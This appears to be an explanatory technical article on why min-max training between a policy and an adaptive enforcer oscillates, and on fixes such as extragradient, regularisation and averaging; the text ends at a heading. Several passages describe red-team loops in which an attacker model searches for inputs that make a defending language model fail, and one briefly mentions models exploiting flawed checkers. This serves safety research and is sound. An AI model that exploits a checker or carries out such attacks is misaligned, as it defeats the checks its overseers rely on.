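# Instability in min-max training between a policy and an adaptive safety enforcer

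## What are the policy and the enforcer, and what does unstable training look like?

Min-max training sets a machine-learning model, called the policy, against a second process, called the enforcer. The policy gives probabilities to actions or outputs, such as a robot's movements or the words of a chatbot's reply. The enforcer penalises or attacks the policy and adjusts its own settings in response to what the policy does. Engineers use such pairs to keep robots within safety limits, hold language models near their starting point, generate realistic images and harden chatbots against abuse. Training is unstable when the pair fails to settle and the policy's behaviour swings, overshoots its target or diverges, even though each side's update rule is sensible on its own.

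Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained a policy to control Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints. Doggo earned reward for reaching goals in an open arena and incurred cost for touching hazards, which often lay in its path. The cost limit was 200 per episode. The enforcer was a single number, the penalty per unit of cost, which rose while cost was above 200 and fell while it was below. Throughout training, cost swung above and below the limit without settling, and the penalty swung too, a quarter of a cycle behind. The penalty lags because it keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when cost has come back down to the limit. At that peak, it pushes cost well below the limit.

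### The basic definitions

In a min-max problem, one side chooses x to make a quantity f(x, y) small, and the other chooses y to make it large. A saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by moving alone. For example, f(x, y) = x² − y² has a saddle point at (0, 0), because changing x alone raises f and changing y alone lowers it.

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the basic method for looking for such a point. Each side takes a small step, of size η, in its own favour:

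x ← x − η ∂f/∂x  and  y ← y + η ∂f/∂y

With η = 0.1, GDA takes the pair (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8), then to (0.64, 0.64), and so on towards the saddle point. This example is easier than training, where each side's best move depends on the other's.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, distinguish whether an equilibrium exists from whether training reaches it. If f is convex in x (bowl-shaped for the side that lowers it) and concave in y (dome-shaped for the side that raises it), and both sides choose from suitably bounded sets, a classical theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Even then, small steps may not lead to it, and GDA can cycle or diverge. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a game between two neural networks is in general neither convex for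 one nor concave for the other, so the classical conditions do not hold. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that such a game has an equilibrium.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state, picks an action in each and collects reward. A constrained Markov decision process expresses safety limits by adding a cost and a cost limit d. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to maximize J(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d. For Doggo, that means reaching as many goals as possible at an average cost of no more than 200 per episode.

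The Lagrangian turns this into a min-max problem by putting a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0

A policy with reward 30 and cost 250, against a cost limit of 200, has a score L of 25 when the multiplier λ is 0.1 and only 5 when λ is 0.5. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy raises L and the multiplier lowers it. When a policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. For a policy below the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. A perfect multiplier would therefore make the score of every unsafe policy arbitrarily low and leave every safe policy with its reward, so the best policy against it is the safe policy with the highest reward.

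Real multipliers do not jump to their best reply. They follow the dual update,

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C(π) − d))

where K_I sets the speed. With K_I = 0.01, a cost of 250 raises λ by 0.5. An unsafe policy is then merely expensive, and it takes repeated violations to make it more so.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution π has moved from that of a reference model, ρ. It is the sum of π(y) ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) over all possible outputs y, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. If ρ gives each of two replies a probability of 0.5 and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The order matters, since swapping π and ρ in this example gives 0.51.

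### Four kinds of enforcer

Strictly, a min-max game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Only some commonly used enforcers meet that condition.

| Enforcer | What it observes | What it adjusts | How fast it can move | A true min-max game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Measured cost against the limit d | One number, λ | K_I times the excess at each update, with no built-in ceiling | Yes |
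| KL coefficient | KL divergence between the policy and a reference | One number, β | At most 2% per update under one rule, a doubling or halving under another | No; a feedback rule that resembles a dual update |
| Discriminator | The policy's outputs alongside real or human-made examples | All the weights of a neural network | One or several gradient steps per policy update | In the original form of the GAN, but not in the common variant |
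| Attacker model | The defending model's responses to attacks | The text of each attack, and the attacker's own weights | Many revisions within one attempt, plus a weight update each round | Only if its reward is exactly the defender's loss |

The multiplier can still be unstable in a true min-max game. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single λ. According to the paper, the problem is worse when a network sets a separate multiplier for every state, partly because the network can spread a penalty from a hazardous state to neighbouring safe states.

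The KL coefficient β weights the penalty on KL divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used such a penalty to keep a language model close to the original while it learned from human ratings. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the KL divergence towards a target. Their rule takes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clips it to the range ±0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. β can therefore change by at most 2% per update, so it needs at least about 35 updates to double.

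*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an older and much more abrupt rule, which doubles β when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. The divergence is measured from the policy just before the update, so the penalty restrains how fast the policy changes but does not limit how far it moves in total.

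Both rules resemble a dual update in which the divergence is the cost and the target is its limit. β moves in the direction that λ would, rising when the divergence is too high and falling when it is too low, as the documentation of PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes. But β changes by a proportion of itself and so never reaches zero, while λ can drop to zero and stay there as long as the policy is safe. Nobody derived these rules as one side of a game, either. Ziegler and colleagues call theirs a controller, and a designer can choose which signal it uses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats steering towards a target divergence as standard, but adjusts its own coefficient by the sign of the reward signal instead.

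The enforcer can be a learned discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). There the policy is a generator that imitates data, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. In the original form, the generator minimizes the same quantity that the discriminator maximizes. Practitioners moved away from this form because, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the generator has almost no gradient to learn from once the discriminator confidently rejects its samples. The common fix is to train the generator to maximize the log-probability that the discriminator is mistaken, which means the game is no longer zero-sum.

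Discriminators are now also used to judge language models' answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward a model with the product of two terms: whether its answer passes a checker, and the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. One use of this reward is to stop the model from exploiting a flawed checker. The two networks have different objectives here as well, so this setup is also close to a min-max game but not strictly one.

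Sources disagree on how fast a discriminator should move. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* preferred one step for each side. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes several discriminator steps per policy update, arguing that a single step leaves the discriminator under-trained and its reward noisy. At either speed, the policy's reward keeps changing during training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a policy to accompany music with chords, cites this changing reward as a cause of instability.

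In a red-team loop, the policy is the defending model, and the enforcer is a second model, the attacker, that searches for inputs that make the defender fail. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes such a loop at OpenAI. The attacker can try a draft attack on the defender, read the response and revise the draft many times before submitting it. Training then updates the weights of both models. The attacker earns reward for a valid failure, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. These rewards are typically asymmetric. If an attack misses its goal but derails the defender's work, neither model might earn a reward, which a zero-sum game rules out.

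Researchers disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a zero-sum game because it yields a theorem that, if a bare refusal scores zero, the defender responds safely to any attacker prompt at equilibrium. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reply that a zero-sum attacker's task is too easy, because it wins by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Their attacker instead earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Both positions can be right, because the theorem describes the end point of training and the objection is about whether training gets anywhere near it.

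The label determines which theorems apply but not whether a run will oscillate, because in all four cases the policy learns from a penalty or reward that depends on its recent behavior.

### Ways of failing to settle

Damping is whatever makes successive swings in an oscillation smaller. For example, if the cost limit is 200, the successive peaks and troughs of a damped cost curve might be 300, 140, 236 and 178 (invented numbers). Each swing is about 60% as large as the one before, so the run will settle if it lasts long enough.

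Overshoot means passing the target before turning back, and it can happen just once. If the target is 200 and cost climbs from 20 to 260 before settling at 200, it has overshot once, by 60. An engineer who cares only about the finished policy may ignore this, but on a physical robot the extra cost is wear or collisions that have already happened.

A limit cycle is a closed loop that training approaches and then repeats, with cost swinging between, say, 150 and 250. Nearby runs settle into the loop whether their swings start out wider or narrower. Some systems instead circle at whatever distance they started from. This is also called cycling, but it isn't a limit cycle because the loop doesn't attract nearby runs. In divergence, the swings grow, for example from 220 to 170 to 245 to 132. In a safety problem, neither cost nor λ can go below zero, so growing swings eventually reach a boundary,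 and the run may then end up in a limit cycle.

Random fluctuation, by contrast, arises because trainers estimate cost from a limited number of episodes. A frozen policy with a true cost of 200 might produce estimates of 190, 215, 204 and 187. These fluctuations have no period, and there is no steady lag between cost and penalty like the one in the Doggo run. Noise can also keep a weakly damped loop oscillating at roughly its own period, which can be hard to tell from a limit cycle on a chart.

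*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three forms of GAN instability: divergence, cycling or oscillation, and mode collapse. Mode collapse, a term specific to GANs, means that the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. This loss of variety can persist while every training curve is flat.

Not every swing is a fault. In the OpenAI loop, the attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that make the defender fail) dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. Wallace and colleagues regard this as healthy. A pair is cycling only if it returns to strategies it had already abandoned, and an ASR curve alone is not enough to tell whether it has.

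### What an average can hide

Suppose training alternates between policies with costs of 100 and 290. The average cost is 195, which is under the limit of 200, but every other policy exceeds the limit by 90.

The dual update tends to produce this kind of record. Each update adds K_I times the excess to λ, so, as Zhang and colleagues write out, λ equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all the excesses so far, provided it never hits zero. If λ goes through a full swing and returns to the same value, the excesses and shortfalls over that swing must cancel, so the average cost is exactly d, whether cost strayed from the limit by 5 or by 150. If λ touches zero during the swing, the average is at or below d. An average at the limit therefore doesn't show that the swings were small.

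Known guarantees for step-by-step methods also typically cover the average iterate, while people who train neural networks need the last one, as Daskalakis and Panageas observe. In the example above, even a mixture policy, which draws one of the run's policies at random, would break the limit half the time. Stooke and colleagues accordingly apply the ideal requirement to every policy in the run, J_C(π_m) ≤ d at each update m. They score a run by adding up only the amounts above the limit, so a cautious stretch cannot offset a dangerous one.

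## Why do two learners circle each other instead of settling?

Circling occurs even in a game where each side controls one number. Let f(x, y) = xy, where the policy chooses x to lower f and the enforcer chooses y to raise it. The saddle point is (0, 0), because f stays at 0 if only one side moves away from it. The slope of f in x is y and its slope in y is x, so the policy lowers x while y is positive, and the enforcer raises y while x is positive.

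With infinitely small steps, the two sides follow

dx/dt = −y  and  dy/dt = x

The squared distance from the solution, r² = x² + y², stays constant because its rate of change is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The pair therefore circles forever at its starting distance. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves along x = cos t and y = sin t, completing a lap every 6.28 units of time. The enforcer's y peaks a quarter of a lap after x, just as the penalty lagged behind cost in the Doggo run.

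### What finite steps do to the circle

Each GDA step is a straight line, so when both learners step at once, the point (x, y) moves along the tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. Daskalakis and Panageas show that the new squared distance from the origin, (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², is 1 + η² times the old one. With η = 0.1, the point goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). A lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther from the origin than it started. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown about 145-fold.

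Smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the pair needs 10,000 steps to cover the same amount of time, and the distance still grows by 65%.

If the two sides take turns instead, so that y responds to the updated x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant. For any η below 2, this confines the pair to an ellipse. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026 indefinitely. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) derives such an ellipse for every bilinear game, meaning one where f is linear in each side's settings. *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of xy with a step of 0.1, in which simultaneous steps diverged while alternating steps stayed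 on a closed path.

The average position can approach the solution even though the pair never does. Each step adds ηx to y, so the sum of all the x values equals the total change in y divided by η. The same holds for y with the sign reversed. After N steps, the average therefore lies at a distance from the solution of

(distance between the start and the end of the run) / (ηN)

After 1,000 alternating steps of size 0.1, the average iterate is at most about 0.02 from the solution. After 1,000 simultaneous steps of the same size, it is about 1.4 away, farther than the starting point, because the last iterates are so far from the solution. The average of simultaneous GDA is close to the solution only if longer runs use smaller steps. With η = 1/√N, the iterates' distance from the solution grows by at most 65% however long the run is, and the average of 10,000 steps is within 0.027 of the solution.

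### Interaction turns the pair and curvature damps it

In xy, neither side has any reason to prefer one value of its own setting over another except through what the other side does. Most games have some curvature of their own. Near a critical point, where both slopes are zero, a smooth f usually looks like

(a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y²

Here a and c measure each side's own curvature and b measures the interaction. The pair then follows

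dx/dt = −ax − by  and  dy/dt = bx − cy

These four coefficients form the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each side's motion depends on both positions. When each side has many settings, a, b and c become matrices arranged in the same layout.

The squared distance now changes at the rate −2ax² − 2cy². The interaction term b cancels out because it moves the pair around the solution without bringing it closer, so all the damping comes from the players' own curvature. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, separate interaction from curvature in the same way for games of any size. They argue that interaction dominates in typical zero-sum games, since otherwise each side would just be solving its own separate problem.

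The eigenvalues of the Jacobian combine the two effects. When a = c, they are −a ± ib, where i is the square root of −1. In general, an oscillating pattern of motion has eigenvalues −δ ± iω, where δ is the rate at which it dies away and ω is the rate at which it turns. In continuous time the pair settles from nearby if δ is positive for every pattern. A finite step also pushes the pair outwards, as it did for xy. One step multiplies the squared size of the pattern by (1 − ηδ)² + η²ω², which is below 1 only if

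η < 2δ / (δ² + ω²)

The pattern with the tightest limit determines the outcome for the whole system. The table below applies the condition to the two-number game with b = 1 and equal curvature on both sides.

| Own curvature (a = c) | Largest stable step | Distance after 1,000 steps of 0.1, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 145 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 54 |
| 0.05 | just under 0.1 | 1.01 |
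| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.007 |

Stronger interaction quickly narrows the range of stable step sizes, because ω is squared in the limit. If b rises from 1 to 10 while the curvature stays at 0.1, the largest stable step falls about a hundredfold, from 0.198 to 0.002. A more forceful enforcer can therefore destabilise a run that was settling.

Curvature on one side can be enough for the learners to settle. With a = 0.2, c = 0 and b = 1, the eigenvalues are about −0.1 ± i, so the damping is the same as if both sides had a curvature of 0.1. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wang and Chizat that partial curvature is generically enough for GDA to converge locally. The exceptions are games in which some rotation involves only the uncurved directions.

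The eigenvalue test also works for pairs that are not zero-sum, such as a language model and its KL coefficient. In these pairs, turning and damping do not separate cleanly, because the two interaction terms no longer have to cancel.

### Where GDA can settle

A local min-max point is a local saddle point, where neither side can gain by making a small move. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that GDA with small enough steps settles at such a point if it starts nearby, provided no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. The game xy violates that condition.

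GDA can also settle at points that are not local min-max points. One example is the origin of f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy. The policy's curvature there is a = −0.25, so the policy could lower f by moving x in either direction while y stays fixed. But the enforcer's curvature, c = 1, outweighs this. The eigenvalues, −0.2 and −0.55, are real and negative, so GDA converges to the origin without rotating.

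Whether this counts as a failure depends on which learner moves last. If the enforcer always gives its best reply, y = 0.6x, then f becomes 0.055x², and the policy's best choice is x = 0. The origin is therefore a reasonable answer if the enforcer will keep adapting, but a poor one if the enforcer is frozen.

Daskalakis and Panageas ran GDA from 10,000 random starts on a polynomial with five critical points. It converged to the only local min-max point in 78% of runs and to a stable critical point that is not a local min-max point in 19%. The remaining 3% did not converge. No run ended at an unstable critical point, which is consistent with their theorem that, for almost all starting positions, GDA does not converge to such points.

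Two learners in a min-max problem can avoid every unstable critical point and still never reach a solution. In minimisation, avoiding those points is nearly enough, because gradient descent then has little to approach except minima.

### Loops that contain no solution

If f is convex in x and concave in y, neither learner's own loss has negative curvature anywhere. In continuous time, the pair's distance from a solution then never grows, so at worst the pair circles forever. Without that condition, curvature can push the pair outwards in one region and inwards in another, and the pair may approach a loop on which the two effects balance.

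Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, construct such a loop by adding a small term to xy:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Half the squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). The y² term is larger close to the origin, so the pair moves outwards there, but far away the y⁴ term is larger and the pair moves inwards. The two terms average r²/2 and 3r⁴/8 around a circle of radius r, and these are equal when r² = 4/3. The pair therefore approaches a loop with a radius of about 1.15, and Hsieh and colleagues prove that this loop exists whenever ε is small enough. No point on the loop is a critical point, so at every position on it at least one side could still improve by moving.

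Their main theorem shows that the problem extends beyond GDA to a wide family of methods, including alternating updates and extragradient, a modified update that does converge on xy. With noisy gradients and steps that shrink at a suitable rate, all of these methods eventually follow the same continuous motion, and if they start near an attracting loop, they converge to it with high probability. Success on xy is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on games that differ from xy only slightly.

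A second example has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4) that training is very unlikely to find. A repelling loop surrounds the solution, and an attracting loop surrounds both. Runs that start outside the inner loop go to the outer one. Averaging does not help here either. Hsieh and colleagues plot the time average of a run, and it settles at a point that is not critical. Averaging worked on xy because the circles were centred on the solution, but loops in a general game need not be.

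Two learners can circle each other even when each one's own problem is well shaped. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) shows this with a game in which the enforcer would always reach its best reply if the policy stayed fixed. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality guarantees this by requiring the enforcer's gradient to be large whenever its reply is far from the best one. The policy's problem is easy too, because against a perfect enforcer it would only have to minimise half its squared distance from the solution. GDA still has an attracting loop, with simultaneous or alternating steps, and runs that start near the loop never come closer to the solution than half the loop's radius.

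The two learners circle each other because the enforcer's reply lags behind the policy. A general guarantee that they settle requires the enforcer to take larger steps than the policy, by a factor on the order of κ², where κ is the game's condition number. κ is high when gradients can change quickly but give the enforcer only a weak pull towards its best reply. For κ = 10, the factor is on the order of 100. In a worst-case analysis, Ha proves that some games in this class trap gradient descent-ascent (GDA), but doesn't estimate how common they are.

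### How a cycle appears or vanishes

A Hopf bifurcation is a change between settling and cycling that occurs when some training setting, such as the step size, passes a critical value. At that value, a pair of eigenvalues −δ ± iω goes from damping to amplification while ω stays above zero, so the pair is still turning. Near the critical value, the distance r from the critical point approximately follows

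dr/dt = μr − kr³

Here μ = −δ is the rate of amplification, and k depends on the game's nonlinearity away from the equilibrium. Suppose k is positive, which mathematicians call the supercritical case. When μ is negative, both terms reduce r and the pair settles. When μ is positive, r grows until the terms cancel at r = √(μ/k), and a pair that starts further out spirals in to the same radius, forming a limit cycle. With k = 1, the radius is 0.1 when μ is 0.01 and 0.2 when μ is 0.04. Because the cycle grows gradually from zero as μ increases, small persistent swings give an early warning.

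The other form, with k negative, is subcritical. While μ is negative, a repelling loop surrounds the stable point. Runs that start inside the loop settle, and runs that start outside it spiral away. As μ rises to zero, the loop shrinks onto the point. After that, no stable state remains nearby, and a run can go from settled to large swings without passing through a small cycle.

Regularisation can move a run across the critical value. Grimmer and colleagues added (α/2)x² − (α/2)y² to the objective, which penalises large weights on both sides and raises each side's own curvature by α. They tested this on a very small GAN trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, whose generator only shifted random noise by a learned amount and whose discriminator was a single logistic unit. Without regularisation, simultaneous GDA spiralled outwards and alternating GDA fell into a stable cycle. As α rose, simultaneous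 GDA also began to cycle. The cycle then shrank and disappeared at some α between 0.4 and 0.6.

They located the change more precisely in a GAN whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each, and where the data and the noise are both +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.2, the cycle vanishes at α ≈ 0.269, and the bifurcation is supercritical.

The eigenvalue test gives that threshold if the discriminator's own curvature is −½ before regularisation, but the objective printed in the paper gives +½. A curvature of +½ damps the oscillation, so GDA with a step of 0.2 would settle without regularisation. The example still correctly illustrates a Hopf bifurcation, but it is poor evidence that this GAN cycles. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses the same objective and may have the same fault.

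The subcritical example from Grimmer and colleagues does agree with the theory. It is a polynomial game in which each player has a curvature of 20 in its own variable and the step size is 0.002. For these values, the condition for a stable step predicts that the origin stops attracting runs once the interaction b exceeds 140, and they saw the change at about 135.

### Noisy gradients and Adam

Trainers estimate gradients from samples and often keep the step size constant, so a real run never fully settles. According to *Asymptotic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Quasi-Feller Systems with Minimal Moment Conditions* (2026), such a run typically approaches an invariant distribution instead, which is a spread of positions that stays the same from one step to the next. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) proves, for one class of learning processes in games, that there is only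 one such distribution and that the process approaches it from any starting point.

The size of the cloud depends heavily on damping. Suppose each gradient in the two-number game has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, with b = 1 and η = 0.1. If both sides have a curvature of 1, the typical distance from the solution is 0.33. If both have a curvature of 0.1, it is 1.4, even though the table shows that the noiseless game settles well there. The typical distance grows without limit as the step size approaches its largest stable value, so a run can pass the eigenvalue test and still swing widely.

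Noise does not reliably break up a limit cycle either. *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) analyses a noisy form of descent-ascent whose noiseless version has a single, strongly attracting cycle. It proves that if a run starts close enough to the cycle, random deviations stay small on each lap and cannot build up enough to drive the system away.

Most GAN studies train with Adam, which adds two things to plain GDA. It follows a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Feng and colleagues prove that Adam diverges on every bilinear game, whatever its settings. They also derive the exact range of stable steps near an equilibrium. Without momentum, the limit on the step is the one given above, multiplied by a constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. Momentum usually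 narrows the range when interaction dominates. In the example with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, momentum at its usual value of 0.9 makes the largest stable step about 19 times smaller. In minimisation, by contrast, more momentum permits larger steps. Adding momentum to plain GDA causes a similar problem. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) cites an earlier proof that, on bilinear games, this method converges only if the momentum is negative and the players take turns.

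Feng and colleagues assume exact gradients in their theory, but they also trained GANs with sampled gradients on two image datasets. Lower momentum gave smaller gradients and better image scores. These results agree in direction with the theory, but neither measurement shows whether the generator and discriminator were circling.

Adam can also make a failed run look successful. When Hsieh and colleagues ran it with default settings on their almost bilinear game, it reduced the cycling and converged to the origin. The training curves would have been flat, as in a successful run, but at the origin the enforcer is at a minimum of the quantity it is supposed to maximise.

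### What the local theory leaves open for large networks

An eigenvalue test needs the Jacobian at the point where training would settle, and nobody knows that point in advance. Large networks also have many combinations of weights that produce the same outputs. Moving between them changes nothing, so the Jacobian has eigenvalues of exactly zero, a case that Daskalakis and Panageas exclude. Even if a point passes the test, training is only guaranteed to settle there if it starts close enough, and the test does not show how close. In the example with the hidden solution, training must start inside the repelling loop, and almost every run starts outside it.

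The theorems about loops, by contrast, describe behaviour far from any solution, but for games designed to have loops. Hsieh and colleagues state that whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, for example of GANs, is an open question. An oscillating curve from a large run does not answer it, because noise can closely resemble a limit cycle.

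## Which changes to the updates make the circling die out?

On xy, GDA spirals outwards because each side responds to where the other was before the step. Ideally, both sides would use the slopes at the point where the step ends, as they do in the proximal point method. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) uses this method as a benchmark. Each proximal point step divides the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², the same factor by which GDA multiplies it. With η = 0.1, 1,000 steps bring the pair 145 times closer to the solution. But the end point depends on both sides' moves, so every step requires solving a set of equations, which usually takes too much computation for neural networks.

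The table compares cheaper changes on xy, with η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0).

| Change to GDA | Typical factor on the squared distance per step | Distance after 1,000 steps | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + η² | 145 | |
| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.007 | Two gradients per step |
| Optimistic updates | (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 | 0.006 | One stored gradient and a lower ceiling on η |
| Regularisation with μ = 0.1 | (1 − ημ)² + η² | 0.007 | In most games, a shifted solution |
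| Averaging all positions | 1 + η² | 1.4 for the average | The pair itself never settles |
| Enforcer four times as fast | 1 + 4η² | Over 300 million | Faster divergence |

### Extragradient: try a step, then take it

Extragradient first makes a trial step and then updates from the original position, using the slopes at the trial point:

x′ = x − ηy  and  y′ = y + ηx

x ← x − ηy′  and  y ← y + ηx′

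From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1). The slope in x there is 0.1, so the real step moves x to 0.99 and y to 0.1. The squared distance from the origin falls from 1 to 0.9901.

The pair converges for any η below 1. It converges fastest at about 0.71, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance. Each step needs two gradients per side, which doubles the computation. The damping depends on η², so it is weak when steps are small. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps reduce the distance by only 5%.

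Large models have many interactions of different strengths, and the strongest one limits the step size for all of them. Suppose one pair of settings has an interaction strength of 1 and another has 0.1. With η = 0.5, the first pair needs 45 steps to come 100 times closer to the solution, and the second needs about 3,700. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows in proportion to the square of the ratio between the strongest and weakest interactions.

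### Optimistic updates: reuse the last gradient

Optimistic updates avoid the second gradient by guessing how the slope will change. If the slope was 0.2 at the last step and is 0.3 now, each side acts as if it were 0.4. On xy, the rule is

x ← x − 2ηy + ηy_prev  and  y ← y + 2ηx − ηx_prev

where y_prev and x_prev are the values one step earlier. At η = 0.1 this damps the circling about as well as extragradient for half the computation. The guess becomes unreliable when the pair turns far in one step, so the method diverges on xy once η exceeds 0.577.

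### Damping can also hold a pair at the wrong point

Grimmer and colleagues derive conditions that show why interaction hurts GDA but helps extragradient. For the two-number game of the previous section, with curvature a on the policy's side and interaction b, extragradient changes the effective curvature from a to roughly

a + η(b² − a²)/2

The interaction between the policy and the enforcer damps the circling under extragradient and amplifies it by the same amount under gradient descent-ascent (GDA). When the interaction is strong, the damping is enough to outweigh a small negative curvature.

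That is a drawback if the negative curvature was pushing the pair away from a bad point, such as the origin of Hsieh and colleagues' almost bilinear game, where Adam also settled. With ε = 0.01 and a constant step of 0.1, extragradient settles at the origin when it starts nearby. Their result that extragradient instead approaches the loop applies to steps that shrink during training, which gradually removes the extra damping.

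Optimistic updates carry the same risk. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, with small enough steps, these updates can settle at every point where GDA can, and in some games at other points too. A flat training curve is therefore weaker evidence of a solution under these methods than under GDA.

### Regularisation: add curvature directly

Regularisation, which the previous section applied to a small GAN, penalises distance from zero by adding (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the objective. On xy, GDA then converges if

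η < 2μ/(1 + μ²)

If μ equals η, a regularised GDA step on xy is exactly the same as an extragradient step.

Extragradient and regularised GDA converge to different points when the solution isn't at zero. On (x − 1)(y − 2), extragradient converges to the solution, (1, 2), but regularised GDA with μ = 0.1 settles at (1.19, 1.88). If x is a cost with a limit of 1 and y is the penalty, the policy stays over the limit permanently, by μ times the penalty.

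A smaller μ reduces this error but also reduces the damping and the largest stable step. Another option is to centre the added terms on the current position and move the centre as training proceeds. Mokhtari and colleagues show that the proximal point method is equivalent to doing this at every step, which is why it doesn't shift the solution.

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) analyse the trade-off in a game where two copies of a language model compete to give the reply a judge prefers. They combine extragradient with a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, weighted by a coefficient β. Each step multiplies their bound on the distance to the regularised solution by 1 − ηβ, where η is the step size. To come within ε of a solution to the original game, they make β proportional to ε, and the number of steps then grows roughly in proportion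 to 1/ε. Noisy gradients leave an error whose bound is proportional to 1/β. Cutting β to a tenth therefore moves the regularised solution closer to the original one, but training may take ten times as long, and noise may leave the models farther from the regularised solution.

### Averaging: a guarantee for points, but not for network weights

Averaging returns the mean of the positions the pair has visited, without changing the updates. It works when f is convex in x and concave in y.

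The proof uses regret, the gap between a side's average result and what the best fixed choice would have achieved against the same moves by the opponent. Small gradient steps keep each side's regret low if its gradients stay bounded. Because f is convex in x, the policy's average position does at least as well against any fixed y as its individual positions did on average. The corresponding statement holds for the enforcer. Neither side can therefore gain more than the sum of the two regrets by moving away from the average pair, so that pair is close to a saddle point.

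*Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) cites a 2009 result by Nedić and Ozdaglar that, if gradients are bounded, the error in the value of f at the averaged iterate shrinks at a rate of 1/√k after k steps of GDA. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many steps.

The argument fails for neural network weights because the loss is not convex in them. For example, if a network's output is the product of its two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Averaging the weights of two safe policies could likewise produce an unsafe one.

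A random mixture of past policies avoids this problem, because its expected reward and cost are the averages of its members' rewards and costs. But a developer would have to store every past model. Zhou and colleagues consider this prohibitive for language models and look for guarantees on the last iterate instead.

Weight averaging can still help in practice. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, trained GANs while keeping running averages of the generator's weights. They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with equal learning rates, lengthening the average from roughly the last 100 updates to roughly the last 10,000 improved FID from 26.1 to 22.4. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the same change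 improved it only from 5.93 to 5.72. Averaging smooths out both circling and sampling noise, and these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

### Different learning speeds need curvature to work with

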